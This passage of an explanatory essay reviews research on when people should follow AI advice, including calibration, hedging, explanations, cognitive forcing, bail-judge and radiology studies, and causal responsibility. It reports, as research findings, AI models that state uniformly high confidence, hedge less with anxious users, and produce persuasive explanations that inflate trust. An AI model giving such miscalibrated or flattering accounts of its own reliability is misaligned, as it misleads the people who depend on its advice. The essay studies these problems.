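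Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse three earlier experiments. In one, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers had suspected that people over-relied on the AI when it gave explanations. Guo and colleagues agreed that people followed it too often, but found that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on hotel reviews, the AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even an ideal reasoner would have gained almost nothing by overriding it.

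In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made a prediction before seeing the AI's were closer to the appropriate level of reliance, but slightly worse at choosing when to follow the AI. So asking for a first answer, as Schemmer and colleagues do, may change the behaviour researchers are trying to measure.

A large discrimination loss does not show that the user was careless. In their main calculations, Guo and colleagues in effect assume that the ideal reasoner knows which source was right in each case, which no real user could know. They reached the same conclusions with a less demanding benchmark, but even that benchmark is a reasoner who has learned from the whole experiment which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong. They also assume that people choose either their own answer or the AI's, so their method does not cover compromises between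 the two.

### The argument for always following

The participants who judged car prices would have done better if they had not used their own judgment. In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013, written in the late 1980s), Lehner, Mullin and Cohen argue more generally that people who can't tell when an aid is wrong should either always follow it or always ignore it, depending on whether they or the aid are more accurate.

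The AI's accuracy and the user's accuracy both include the cases that both get right, so they differ only in the cases that one gets right and the other gets wrong. Whichever source is more accurate overall must therefore be right more often when the two disagree. A user who can't tell which disagreements the AI gets right should side with the more accurate source every time.

Lehner and colleagues describe an aid that is right 70% of the time and a person who is right 60% of the time alone. The person considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, but cannot tell good advice from bad. When they reject advice, they have less time left to solve the problem themselves, so their accuracy falls to 40%. Overall, they are right 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55% of the time, which is worse than the 60% they would achieve without the aid. The fall to 40% is an assumption, but without it they would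 still be right only 65% of the time, compared with 70% if they always followed the advice.

Some ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice helps, but it may not be enough for the person to outperform the aid. If they accept 70% of the correct advice and 30% of the wrong advice, they are right 66% of the time, which is more often than when working alone but less often than the aid. If they accept 90% of the correct advice and 10% of the wrong advice, they are right 68% of the time, even with an aid that is right only 55% of the time. A developer might therefore help people more with a weaker system whose mistakes they can recognise than with a stronger one whose mistakes they can't.

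People can also gain by knowing their own limits. Lehner and colleagues imagine someone who predicts, before seeing any advice, whether they can solve a problem alone, and who is right about this 70% of the time. This person accepts the aid's recommendation on every problem they expect to get wrong and solves the rest alone. They reach 74% accuracy, compared with the aid's 70%, even though they cannot judge its advice at all.

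*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* raises the question of why a person should receive the AI's advice at all if always following it is best, setting aside legal and ethical reasons for keeping a person involved. Those reasons may be good, but an organisation that relies on them should not also expect the person to make the decisions more accurate.

### How people and AI do together

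Most experiments fit the argument. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, on much the same scale as Cohen's *d*), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

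The average conceals two opposite results. When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI (*g* = −0.54). When people were better alone, the combination did better than either (*g* = 0.46). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
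| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. This is plausible for the bird task, since participants could not have beaten both sources without some ability to tell which answers to trust. Egocentric discounting could explain the losses more simply, because it makes people do worse than a better advisor whether or not they can recognise its mistakes.

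The results varied greatly, and the experiments predate many of today's systems. Most involve choosing between fixed options. Human-AI combinations did better in open-ended tasks such as writing than in these choices, though not clearly better than the better of the human or the AI alone.

More recent work shows that combining people and AI can succeed. Gor and colleagues observed trivia teams that did better with AI than the teams or the AI did alone, on questions written to be hard for both in different ways. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses, in which mixed groups of doctors and AI models did better than doctors or models alone because the doctors and models made different mistakes. So a hospital can combine several opinions instead of following the AI or leaving the decision to one doctor.

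### What judges know that the algorithm doesn't

The argument for always following AI advice assumes that users cannot tell good advice from bad. The usual reply is that people know things about a case that the AI does not. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested how much such knowledge helps bail judges in a large American city. An algorithm gave each defendant risk scores and recommended release or detention. By law, judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime before the case ended.

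Judges might override the algorithm because they disagree about who is risky, or because they want to release more or fewer people. To separate these reasons, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared those 80 with the 80 whom the algorithm rated least risky. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in leniency would have released the same people, so the rate of misconduct among those released would have been the same.

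But some of the people the algorithm would have released were in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if free. The researchers estimated this from similar defendants who came before other judges, which was possible because the courts assigned cases more or less at random.

On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen whom to override at random. The results were similar for particular kinds of misconduct and particular groups of defendants, so different priorities probably don't explain the gap.

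All the judges had information that the algorithm lacked, so having it does not explain why some made better decisions than others. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else, released before trial, had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

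Good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Requiring every judge to follow the algorithm would have stopped the best ones from improving on it. To decide who should have discretion, a court would have to compare outcomes, because counting overrides would not have distinguished the good judges from the bad. A judge who has never seen such a comparison has little way of knowing which group they belong to, though this does not settle whether any particular bad override deserves blame.

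### When mistakes have different costs

The source that makes more mistakes can be the better one to follow, because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that in 1,000 scans an AI misses 20 bleeds and raises 10 false alarms, while a radiologist misses 5 bleeds and raises 45 false alarms. The AI makes 30 mistakes and the radiologist 50. But if missing a bleed is as bad as ten false alarms, the AI's mistakes are as bad as 210 false alarms (20 × 10 + 10) and the radiologist's as bad as 95 (5 × 10 + 45).

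This changes the argument but doesn't refute it. A radiologist who can't tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice should always follow the source whose mistakes do less harm, or use a rule that depends on what the advice says, such as accepting every flag but rereading every unflagged scan. Neither approach requires knowing which flags are false. But someone must decide how bad a missed bleed is compared with a false alarm, and a hospital that leaves this to each radiologist will find it hard to say later that one of them overrode the AI too often.

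A decision may also have different consequences for the person making it than for everyone else. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases, perhaps because it made leniency less risky for the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) followed up their bail study with *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, which found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, while misconduct hardly changed. Following advice can therefore reflect a judge's own interests as much as their view of the advice.

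### When conditions change

An AI that was more accurate than its users last year may not be this year, or with different patients. The trivia teams could adapt to such differences because they could stop an AI teammate from answering certain questions on its own. They did this more often on topics where the AIs were weak, such as music, and eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have by leaving the AIs active. But 73% of these decisions came later than ideal, even though the players saw almost immediately whether an AI had been right.

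*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and finds that most gave participants little opportunity to learn. Human–AI combinations seemed to do better when participants were told how their decisions had turned out. This evidence is tentative, because the studies differed in other ways too. If the pattern holds up, the combinations' poor average results are partly due to experiments that gave people little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

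Suppose a hospital's radiologists are right 60% of the time on their own, and its AI's accuracy falls from 75% to 55% after the hospital buys a new scanner. The radiologists should now stop following the AI. A hospital that tracked outcomes would probably notice the drop, since the AI would get about 27 of 50 cases right instead of about 37, but a radiologist who never learns the outcomes would not. If the hospital has also told its radiologists to follow the AI every time, they may no longer record the independent readings that would reveal the problem. A hospital that adopts such a rule is therefore responsible for checking that the AI is still more accurate than its radiologists, and it can hardly blame a radiologist for following the rule after the AI has become less accurate.

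## Presenting advice so that people follow it when it is right

A hospital decides who uses an AI and when, but the developer largely decides what appears on the screen. The developer can show an answer alone, an answer with a percentage, or several paragraphs of reasoning, either before or after the user has made up their mind. Most of these choices change how often people follow the advice, but few make people much better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

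### What a cue has to do

A cue such as "I'm not sure" helps people tell an AI's correct advice from its wrong advice only if it appears more often with one than with the other.

| Where the AI hedges | Right answers hedged | Wrong answers hedged | Chance that a hedged answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| Half of all answers, at random | 150 | 50 | 25% |
| Half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones | 15 | 50 | 77% |

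In the first two rows the hedge carries no information, because 25% of all the answers are wrong anyway. Like any general warning, it can only make users more sceptical of correct and wrong advice alike. In the third row, a user can find half of the AI's mistakes by double-checking only the 65 hedged answers. Skitka's group put the word "Verify" on every instruction in its simulated cockpit, so students could not use it to decide which instructions to check.

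### Calibration

An AI's stated confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the AI is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. The three AIs below each give 200 answers and get 150 right.

| | Stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| AI A | 75% on all 200 answers | 75% |
| AI B | 95% on 100 answers | 95% |
| | 55% on the other 100 | 55% |
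| AI C | 99% on 100 answers | 95% |
| | 90% on the other 100 | 55% |

A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to follow. B is calibrated, and its confidence is useful. C is badly calibrated, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones as well as B's does. A user who knew C's record could treat "90%" as a warning, but a new user would trust those answers far too much.

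Researchers therefore measure both calibration and discrimination. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. It is zero for A and B and 19.5 percentage points for C. They measure discrimination by how often a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. The result is 50% for A, no better than chance, and 77% for B and C.

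### What reaches the user

Language models often contain better information about their own accuracy than their users see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's internal confidence with people's confidence in its answers. They measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which chatbots do not normally display. Participants read the model's answer to an exam or trivia question, along with its explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

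The three models' internal confidence scored between 75% and 78% on the measure just described, while participants who read the ordinary explanations scored about 60%. Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions, by more than the models' internal confidence did.

In a second experiment, the explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and varied in length. The wording strongly affected how much participants believed the answer, and so did the length. People had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training contributes to this problem, because developers train models on people's ratings and people like long, detailed answers.

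The researchers then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence, by keeping only the responses where the two happened to agree. Participants' estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate than before. They could tell that an answer was doubtful, but they didn't know a better one. In 82% of cases across these experiments, they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

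All three models are now old, but this last problem does not depend on the model. A warning helps only if the user can act on it, for example by looking the answer up or asking a colleague. If a hospital displays "low confidence" beside a flag but gives the radiologist no time for a second look, the hospital bears much of the responsibility for what follows.

### When calibrated confidence misleads

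An AI's confidence can be calibrated and informative but still hard to use, because the user has an opinion too. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that in some situations a rational person cannot reach the best decisions with a perfectly calibrated AI. The proof assumes that a rational person never becomes less willing to act on a claim when their own confidence in it, or the AI's, increases.

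Suppose a perfectly calibrated AI puts the chance of a bleed at 30% for 100 scans and at 70% for another 100. The radiologist has looked at every scan, knows the patients' histories and finds some scans suspicious. The table gives the number of scans that really show a bleed.

| | AI's confidence 30% | AI's confidence 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist not suspicious | 3 of 60 | 48 of 50 |
| Radiologist suspicious | 27 of 40 | 22 of 50 |

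When the AI and the radiologist both lean towards a bleed, they are wrong more often than right. This could happen if both tend to mistake calcifications for bleeds, while only the AI detects faint bleeds. The most accurate rule is to report a bleed when exactly one of them leans towards it, which gets 160 of the 200 scans right. But few radiologists would drop a suspected bleed *because* the AI agreed with them. The best rule that a rational radiologist would follow is to report a bleed when at least one of them leans towards it, which gets 154 right.

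Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence *human-aligned* if there are no such reversals, meaning that the chance of a bleed never falls as the AI's and the user's confidence rise. A developer can achieve this by calibrating the AI separately for each level of the user's confidence. In the example, the AI would show about 68% instead of 30% for the scans in the bottom left, and 44% instead of 70% for those in the bottom right. The radiologist could then report a bleed whenever the figure was above 50%. This method would require radiologists to record an opinion on every scan before seeing the AI's, and somebody to collect enough of these records, with outcomes, to do the calibration.

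The benefit of alignment may be small. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested it on 703 people with a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw a calibrated AI's confidence and could change their guess. The researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards players saw. When a player's first guess was poor, good alignment raised the chance of switching to the best guess by at least 15 percentage points. A developer cannot choose what evidence its users have already seen, but it can adjust the AI's confidence to suit them. When the researchers did this and kept the cards the same, the improvement was only about 2 points. They expect a finer adjustment to do better, and *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*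 (2026) proves that perfect alignment also lets people learn the best rule more efficiently.

Even when an AI's confidence is justified, displaying it can also make users overconfident in their own wrong answers. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), participants' confidence in their own judgment drifted towards the AI's displayed confidence. Most of those whose calibration worsened became overconfident, and they then adopted fewer of the AI's correct predictions.

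### Percentages and phrases

Even a good confidence estimate helps users only if they understand it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about displays such as "85% confident". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

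Phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain" are ambiguous too. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites decades of research in which people interpreted the same phrase differently.

Warren and colleagues then compared several formats in an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a drug. Some versions showed confidence as a percentage (85% or 30%), some as a label (high or low), and some in words, such as "Plant experts agree". High confidence raised the answer's average accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, a very small change for such different levels of confidence, and the format made no significant difference. The researchers assigned both high and low confidence to right and wrong answers, so the experiment measured how strongly people reacted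 to the displays but could not test whether an accurate display would help them.

Once they learned whether the answer was right, participants lost more trust in a chatbot that had shown high confidence than in one that had shown low confidence. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should therefore lean towards caution. This would protect the developer's reputation, but it's less clearly good for users. If a chatbot correctly tells someone with a sudden, severe headache to go to hospital but adds that it isn't sure, they may stay at home.

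Where the hedges fall probably matters more than their format. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) used a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out and places it. The person knows the target pattern but can't see the AI's board. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of such games, varying what the AI told its partner, and asked whether they would accept the AI's move.

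| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same description, with hedges where the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the AI's board | 65% | 30% |

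With the original message, which often just repeated the person's own vague words, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A precise description helped considerably, without reducing how many correct moves they accepted, because they could compare it with the piece they had in mind. Well-placed hedges helped further, but the researchers placed them knowing which moves were wrong, which no real system could do. When the researchers used the AI's own uncertainty to place the hedges instead, participants accepted 18 percentage points fewer correct moves than with the description alone, and only 7 points fewer wrong ones. On these moves, the AI's uncertainty was no better than chance at separating right from wrong.

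Poelitz and colleagues also found why the AI's uncertainty was such a poor guide. When they added similar-looking pieces to the board, three models made far more mistakes but reported hardly more uncertainty. The models tended to choose a wrong piece almost as confidently as the right one. Developers can quickly reword a model's hedges, but making the model uncertain when it is likely to be wrong is much harder.

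In ordinary use, models may hardly hedge at all. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews research in which models tended to give decisive answers rather than express uncertainty. In one set of experiments, their stated confidence averaged 94% regardless of the quality of their reasoning. In another, they were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, although these users have the most at stake.

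Marking the doubtful parts of an answer shows users where to look, but it may not help them catch errors. In the experiment described in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marks on individual words made people agree with the AI more without making them better at spotting its errors. Marking uncertain relations within the answer led people to click on fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they used the marks as a substitute for checking.

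### A forecast of 49 feet

Weather forecasters faced the same problem before chatbots existed. In early 1997, the US National Weather Service forecast that the Red River would crest at 49 feet in Grand Forks, North Dakota, and gave no margin of error. The city raised its levees slightly above that height. In April, the river rose to about 54 feet and flooded much of the city. Roger Pielke, a political scientist who studied the disaster in *Who Decides?* (1999), found that people had taken the forecast as the maximum height the river would reach, and afterwards they blamed the forecasters.

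The forecast was wrong in this case, so relying on it was not misuse in the sense used here. It may still have been a well-founded best estimate, but rivers often rise above those. Suppose that such forecasts have errors with a standard deviation of 4 feet and are too low as often as too high. If the forecast is 49 feet, a levee that holds back 52 feet of water has a 23% chance of being too low. A city that knows only the forecast may think it has 3 feet to spare. Knowing the 23% chance would give it a strong reason to build higher or prepare to evacuate.

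City officials could have asked how far off earlier forecasts had been, but the Weather Service had made those forecasts and was better placed to publish the past errors alongside its new forecast. An AI developer is in a similar position when its product gives a single figure, such as a dose or a date, without a range.

### Explanations

An explanation could help people by persuading them to accept correct advice they would otherwise have rejected, or by exposing a flaw in wrong advice. But a language model can write a persuasive explanation for almost any answer.

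The most encouraging evidence comes from a 2026 experiment with 101 American radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave each radiologist 20 real cases. A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's advice as a brief diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

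| Format of the advice | AI's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed correct diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8% | 30.4% |

(The last two columns cover cases in which the diagnosis and its explanation were both right or both wrong.)

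Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the advice was correct. The list may have looked complete and led radiologists to stop considering diagnoses that were not on it.

The evidence against lists is stronger than the evidence for reasoning. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning followed wrong diagnoses just as often as those who saw only a brief diagnosis. They also had better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. Their advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for this statistically, but it disappeared when the analysis included only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. That analysis left out many of the cases in which the format could have mattered. The figures for wrong diagnoses come from few cases,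 which differed between formats, and GPT-4 was wrong on only 4 of the 20 when it reasoned step by step.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 members of the public answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI that was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the AI's answer | Participants right when the AI was right | Participants right when the AI was wrong |
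|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

An explanation alone made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more accurate in both cases. A source can contradict the AI's answer, and 45 participants wrote that they had changed their own answers for this reason. Explanations sometimes revealed the AI's errors too. Participants agreed with 83% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, but with 70% when it contradicted itself.

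The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Invented sources would probably do harm, because participants wrote that just seeing links made an answer more credible, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on one.

The best display depends on how often the AI is right. Based on the figures in the table, people would get more questions right with sources alone than with both sources and explanations if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time and people behave the same way, they would get about 74% of questions right with both and 69% with sources alone. A developer with an accurate system could therefore defend adding explanations, even though they make its rare mistakes harder to catch.

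*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. The puzzle and used-car experiments both fit this finding. In the puzzle experiment, people could check a precise description against the piece they had in mind. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that showing agreement between the AI's two assessments raised adherence but didn't help people spot errors, since agreement gave them nothing to check. A radiologist would probably gain more from a box around the suspected bleed than from a paragraph on why bleeds look bright.

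Developers can't rely on users to report whether an explanation helped. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who saw explanations were no more or less confident in their decisions than people who saw none, and both groups reported relying on the AI about equally.

### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* means designing a system so that people have to think about a problem before they can accept the AI's answer. It might make them wait for the advice or ask for their own answer first. The idea is that someone who has already formed a view will compare the AI's answer with their own instead of just accepting it.

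*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested several such designs on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. When it named the wrong ingredient, 64% of people followed it under the ordinary designs and 48% under cognitive forcing. Only 8% found the right ingredient despite the wrong advice under the ordinary designs, compared with 27% under cognitive forcing. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so cognitive forcing removed only part of the harm done by wrong advice.

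Overall accuracy barely changed, at 57% with forcing and 56% without. These averages imply that when the AI was right, forcing lowered people's accuracy from about 72% to 67%. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss nearly cancelled the larger gain when it was wrong. Forcing does seem to have helped people tell good advice from bad, since it reduced their acceptance of wrong advice much more than of correct advice. Its benefit would be clearer where wrong advice is common or especially dangerous.

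Participants found the system more complex with cognitive forcing. Those who liked and trusted a design more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a developer that chooses designs by customer satisfaction may choose the wrong one. Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy demanding thinking clearly did better with forcing at the harder task of naming both the right ingredient and its best replacement.

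Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* reports that three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias when 373 people used AI recommendations to judge whether psychiatric patients would become violent. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions studies in which forcing made automation bias worse. Newer designs are meant to direct people's thinking more precisely. With one design in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users pick a step in the AI's plan and identify the assumptions behind it. In the dosing example, such a prompt might have reminded the doctor that the standard dose was meant for patients with healthy kidneys.

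### Advice before or after the user's own judgment

Asking for the user's answer first also gives the deployer the independent readings it needs to keep comparing the AI with its staff. But advice given after the user has answered may come too late to help. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which computer suggestions improved diagnosis when doctors saw them before forming a first hypothesis and hardly helped afterwards. A doctor who is still undecided may consider a rare disease because the AI mentions it, but one who has already decided has to change their mind, which the clinicians in Nairobi were reluctant to do.

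Early advice has the opposite drawback, because it can steer the doctor towards the AI's mistakes. The doctor's agreement is then weak evidence that the AI is right. Guo and colleagues found mixed results in the rearrest experiment, which suggests that neither order is clearly better.

The better order probably depends on the task. If the main danger is that nobody thinks of the right answer, as with rare diseases, the AI's advice should come first. If people can solve the problem themselves and the danger is that they stop trying, the advice should come after they have made their own attempt. A hospital that shows advice first could still ask for an independent reading on a random sample of cases, perhaps one in twenty, to keep track of both accuracies, which would take little extra time.

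### Questions that draw out missing facts

None of these methods helps if the AI gives wrong advice because it lacks a fact that only the user knows. The AI needs to ask for that fact before it advises. Without instructions to ask, models often guess, but the tests by Hua and colleagues showed that simple instructions make them ask more.

Poelitz and colleagues measured this in the puzzle task. As instructions became vaguer, three models made more mistakes and reported more uncertainty. Yet GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in only 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-5 in 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were fairly well aimed. It asked one in 22% of the turns where the recorded AI player had picked the wrong piece and in 11% of those where it had picked the right one. (This held when the models saw the board as an image. When they read a description of it, the questions were not reliably better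 aimed.)

Questions take time to answer, and a chatbot that asks ten of them before giving any advice will lose users. The best questions are those whose answers could change the advice. Whether a headache came on suddenly can determine whether the user should rest in a dark room or call an ambulance, so it is worth asking even if most people say no. Age may matter less if the advice would be the same at 30 and at 50.

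An AI can also ask a question instead of giving a verdict. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people judged information better when an AI phrased its assessment as a question than when it explained its reasoning or gave no feedback. A question leaves users to reach their own conclusion, so it would be a poor way to give urgent advice, such as telling someone to call an ambulance.

### Advising only when it is likely to help

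An AI could also stay silent when its advice is unlikely to improve the decision. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024) observe in *The Value of AI Advice* that advice can improve a decision only if it contradicts the person's first judgment. But contradictions take time to resolve, and experts sometimes resolve them wrongly. The paper proposes an advisor that learns how accurate a particular expert is on different kinds of cases and how readily the expert accepts advice. The advisor speaks up only when the expected benefit outweighs the lost time and the risk of error.

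For a yes-or-no decision the calculation is simple. If the AI and the expert disagree, exactly one of them is right. Write *q* for the chance that it is the AI and *a* for the chance that the expert switches, and suppose that the expert is equally likely to switch either way. Speaking up then changes the expected number of right decisions by

a × q − a × (1 − q) = a(2q − 1)

If the AI is right in 80% of such disagreements and the expert switches half the time, each piece of advice adds 0.3 right decisions on average. If the AI is right in only 55%, each piece adds 0.05. If resolving a disagreement takes time worth a tenth of a right decision, the AI should give advice only in the first case, even though its advice in the second would be right slightly more often than not.

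Wolczynski and colleagues tested their method on real data with simulated experts, whose behaviour they modelled on earlier studies of people. The method added more value than ordinary advisors and did not make the experts perform worse. Real experts might be less predictable, and they might change their behaviour once they knew that the AI was choosing when to give advice. The method also requires detailed records of each expert's mistakes, which many doctors would not want their employer to keep.

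A more serious problem is that people tend to take the absence of advice as a sign that nothing is wrong. In the Nottingham study, readers missed more of the cancers that the AI had not marked. An AI that withholds advice because it seems unlikely to help would look the same as one that has found nothing wrong. The display would have to distinguish "no bleed found" from "no advice on this scan".

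Selective advice also moves responsibility towards the developer and the deployer. Suppose an AI detects a bleed but doesn't flag it because this radiologist usually rejects its flags. The radiologist can't be at fault for rejecting advice they never saw. Whoever set the threshold for showing advice decided, in effect, that the interruption was not worth it, and should be able to justify that decision to the patient.

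### Developers' written rules

Some AI companies publish rules for how their models should advise people. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models were supposed to express uncertainty whenever it would or should influence what the user does, and to be more explicit about it when a mistake could cause serious harm. They were generally to use everyday phrases such as "I think" rather than percentages. Under the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should be calibrated, convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and volunteer information that the user would probably want.

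Claude's constitution and the Model Spec both leave the final choice with the user in ordinary matters. Under the constitution, Claude can voice concerns about how someone wants a task done but should respect their wishes. The Model Spec similarly lets a model point out a likely mistake while respecting the user's decision. A model that follows these rules will sometimes give correct advice, see the user reject it and then help with the worse plan. Pressing harder would persuade some of these users, but it would also lead others to follow the model when it is wrong.

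The rule about influencing what the user does is sensible because it discourages hedges that appear on every answer and tell people nothing. But a written rule cannot make a model's uncertainty accurate. In the puzzle experiment, an AI that hedged whenever its uncertainty was high would arguably have followed both documents, but its partners would still have accepted half of its wrong moves.

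## Causal responsibility and ways to calculate shares of it

A radiologist who rejects a correct AI flag is rarely the only one who could have prevented the harm, since the developer's and the hospital's choices also affect the outcome. Researchers have proposed several ways to calculate each party's share of causal responsibility, and these methods can give very different results for the same person.

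### The but-for test

The usual test of causation asks whether the harm would have happened but for what a party did. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes it as perhaps the most widely used test in injury cases, though courts ask for more than this. The radiologist in the opening case meets it. If they had accepted the flag, the treating doctor would have withheld the drug and the patient would have escaped the damage. (This assumes that the drug did the damage. If the original bleed would have done just as much, nobody's decision meets the test.)

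The treating doctor also meets the test, and the hospital may too, if requiring a second opinion on every overridden flag would have saved the patient. The developer is harder to judge because nobody can be sure whether the radiologist would have taken this flag seriously if there had been fewer false ones in the past. The test tends to identify many contributors and doesn't rank them.

The test can also miss contributors altogether. Suppose two radiologists read every scan, and both miss a bleed. If one report of a bleed is enough to stop the drug, each radiologist meets the test, because either could have saved the patient alone. But if the hospital stops the drug only when both report a bleed, a single miss is enough to cause the harm. Neither radiologist then meets the test, because the other's miss would still have led to the drug, and the injury seems to have no cause among the readers.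 Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Halpern's example is a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough.

### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by counting how many other things would have had to be different before a party's act became decisive. If *k* is the smallest such number, the party's degree of responsibility is

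1 / (1 + k)

A party that did not contribute has a degree of 0. In an election won by 6 votes to 5, each winning voter was decisive, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. In an 11-to-0 vote, five other people would have had to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6.

When one report of a bleed would have stopped the drug, either radiologist could have stopped it alone, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. When the hospital required two reports, the colleague's report would also have had to change, so each has a degree of 1/2. This seems reasonable, since under the stricter rule neither could have saved the patient alone.

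These degrees need not add up to 1, so an insurer could not use them directly to divide a bill. The two radiologists' degrees add up to 2 under one rule and 1 under the other. The exact formula is also somewhat arbitrary. Halpern calls it naive and mentions an alternative, 1/2ᵏ, which would reduce each voter's degree in the 11–0 election from 1/6 to 1/32.

### What goes into the model

A bigger difficulty is that the result depends on how one describes the events. Halpern discusses two children, Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though it broke the bottle. Under a more elaborate definition that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, Suzy is correctly the only cause if the model includes whose rock hit the bottle, but Billy is also a cause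 if the model includes only who threw.

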